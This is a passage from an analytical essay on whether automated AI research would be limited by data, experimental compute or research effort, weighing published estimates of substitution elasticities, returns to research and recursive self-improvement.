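Companies report similar successes in their own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page report on the models' safety and capabilities doesn't mention that Sol trained Luna. Training a smaller model with known techniques is useful, but it is closer to the speedrun than to inventing SDPO.

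### Improving data by running comparisons

If AI systems are best at work with a clear score, they may be well suited to improving datasets. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by experiment. They could change a filter or a mixture of sources, train a model on the result, and see whether it does better. On this view, data's role in past progress matters little for the speed of automated research. It could even be encouraging, because it would mean that progress came from the kind of work that is easiest to automate.

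The comparisons can require little compute. The largest models in the experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets each took 10¹⁹ operations to train. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can do that in about seven hours. A laboratory that set aside 10,000 such chips could therefore run more than 30,000 comparisons a day, far more than human researchers could design and interpret.

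This seems a strong answer to anyone who thinks a data bottleneck must slow automated research down, but it has limits. With thousands of filters, some will win by luck or because they happen to suit the benchmark, so the laboratory has to keep some tests in reserve. Small-scale comparisons can also favor filters that are too strict for large models. Checking the best candidates at full scale takes far more compute, and at that stage AI researchers lose much of their advantage.

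AI systems that do AI research are also limited by the data available to them. By comparing methods, they can find better ways to select and rewrite the text a laboratory has, but filtering that text can't supply measurements that nobody has taken.

### The case for compute as the limit

Many people who study automated research expect compute for experiments to be a tighter limit than ideas or data. They argue that thinking produces proposals, but only experiments show which ones work. Adding researchers would then lengthen the queue for the same chips. More chips would shorten the queue, but more data from outside would not. One could still call this a content bottleneck, since experimental results are a kind of content.

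How serious the problem is depends on how far research effort can replace compute, which is the elasticity *s* from the earlier formula with compute in place of content. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The reasoning is that when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other:

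log(compute per researcher) = constant + *s* × log(pay / price of compute)

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company with *s* = 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, one with *s* = 1 uses ten times as much, and one with *s* = 2.58 uses about 380 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated *s* at 2.58. At that value, research effort replaces compute easily, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop an acceleration. But a second version of their model led to the opposite conclusion. This version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though a unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of *s* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate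 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year covered. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it means the number of large experiments a company can run is the same every year. The estimate near zero may depend heavily on that assumption.

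The main disagreement is whether small experiments are informative enough. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. AI systems might also become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which would have the same effect as buying more chips. But Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some innovations are also useless until models are large enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

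A common reply is that better software lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same compute, which is true if useful experiments can keep using models of the same quality. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that quality. But if it also uses the method to train a better leading model, and experiments have to keep up with that model, it can run no more of them than before.

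### Estimates of the speed-up

Davidson, writing for Forethought, applies the earlier formula with equal weights and a fairly low *s* of about 0.83 (so *r* = −0.2). Unlimited research effort would then raise the pace of software progress to at most 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. A compute limit of this kind would therefore still allow a very large speed-up.

The equal weights matter as much as *s*. For a laboratory with today's chips and one slow researcher, the same formula would imply that no number of extra researchers could make it more than 32 times faster. That is hard to believe, because thousands of researchers surely achieve more than 32 times as much as one slow one. Nobody knows whether today's laboratories also have room for many more researchers or already have about as many as their chips can support.

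Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, approach the question through the returns to research. If doubling research inputs eventually doubles the efficiency of software, the returns are 1. Above 1, AI systems that do their own research could keep accelerating. Below 1, the acceleration fades. For OpenAI since late 2022, they put yearly growth (in natural logarithms) at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, so the returns are

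1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If the chips are fixed, only the third that belongs to research effort can grow, and the figure drops to about 0.3. Ho has since raised his estimate of software progress from threefold to tenfold a year, which would roughly double both results, but the result for fixed chips would still be only about 0.7. These figures also assume *s* = 1, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

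Ho and Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that more analysis of existing data would not help much and that researchers should run experiments. They suggested measuring how much software progress comes from data, randomly assigning researchers compute budgets to see how much less they achieve with fewer chips, and testing how well small-scale methods work at larger scales. The later comparison of seven recipes and seven datasets is a first step toward measuring how much progress comes from data.

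No similar study of compute budgets seems to exist, but a recent pilot used the same kind of design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Varying the number of chips people get would test the compute argument directly, and varying their access to a company's internal records would show how much know-how and records of failures help.

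Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, because people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this by raising research effort to a power below 1. If the power were 0.5, a hundred times the effort would give only ten times the progress, even with plenty of chips and data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. It measures models on an index, for which Epoch AI reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimates the actual gain at 9% per point, though the gain has been rising.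 Over the four points between Sol and Astra, a 9% gain per point would make research about 41% more productive, compared with about 75% for a 15% gain.

They list data as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and three uses of compute. But they also cite an argument that data won't become a bottleneck, because most past progress in methods has let models learn more from the same data. Their 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it can't show which bottleneck is keeping the figure low.

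### A laboratory with no new outside data

A thought experiment can separate the compute limit from the content limit. Suppose a laboratory has unlimited AI researchers that cost nothing to run, but a fixed supply of chips for training and experiments. It keeps its existing data and models but receives no new text, human-written tasks, expert advice, measurements or other content from outside.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates software progress with fixed compute and automated researchers. It counts better data as part of software, and the only inputs to software progress are thinking and compute for experiments. The simulation therefore assumes that a laboratory can keep improving its data without outside sources. Whether a laboratory could do this depends on the kind of data.

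In this case training runs don't grow, so a shortage of ordinary text would not get worse. Laboratories need more text mainly because their training runs keep getting larger.

The AI researchers could still look for ways for models to learn more from that text. But the largest reductions so far in the data needed came from averaging many models or training for hundreds of passes, both of which used extra compute. With a fixed number of chips, the laboratory would have to find methods that don't need extra compute.

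Filtering and rewriting a fixed stock of data would also keep helping for a while, but the gains would shrink as the researchers found the best selections.

Graded practice would probably help the most. The automated researchers could write as many mathematics and programming problems as they wanted, along with the graders, and spend as long as they liked checking them for loopholes. Chips would then limit how many of these problems a model could practise on. The compute to train on one task typically costs about $2,400, so $1 billion would cover roughly 400,000 tasks. The researchers would therefore try to choose the most useful tasks and make each attempt cheaper.

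AI systems barred from using outside data could still study AI itself, since every training run produces new facts about how models learn. The ban would hardly matter there, and the main limits would be chips and judgment. Past progress gives a rough idea of how much a fixed supply of chips would slow them. Forethought cites an estimate that efficiency improved about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the compute that laboratories actually used, doubling every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a laboratory with far more compute might be able to find better methods that nobody could have noticed at 10¹⁸ operations.

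The laboratory could not learn unrecorded facts about the world unless they followed from its existing data. It could not find out which patients react badly to a new drug, how a new alloy wears after ten years at sea, or what a company's customers will think of a product that does not exist yet. It would also have no information about events after the doors closed. It could not recover an expert's skill that had left no trace in the data, although it might invent a different way to do the same job.

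Its models could therefore become far better at mathematics, programming and AI research while improving much less at medicine or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI systems, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They consider it possible that only the narrow ones will accelerate.

Better reasoning would reduce how much new experimental data AI systems need, but it might not shorten the wait for that data. Suppose chemists would have tested 1,000 candidate drugs, and AI systems can use existing data to rule out all but 20. That eliminates 98% of the tests. But if each test takes a year and the chemists could have run all 1,000 at once, the answer still takes a year.
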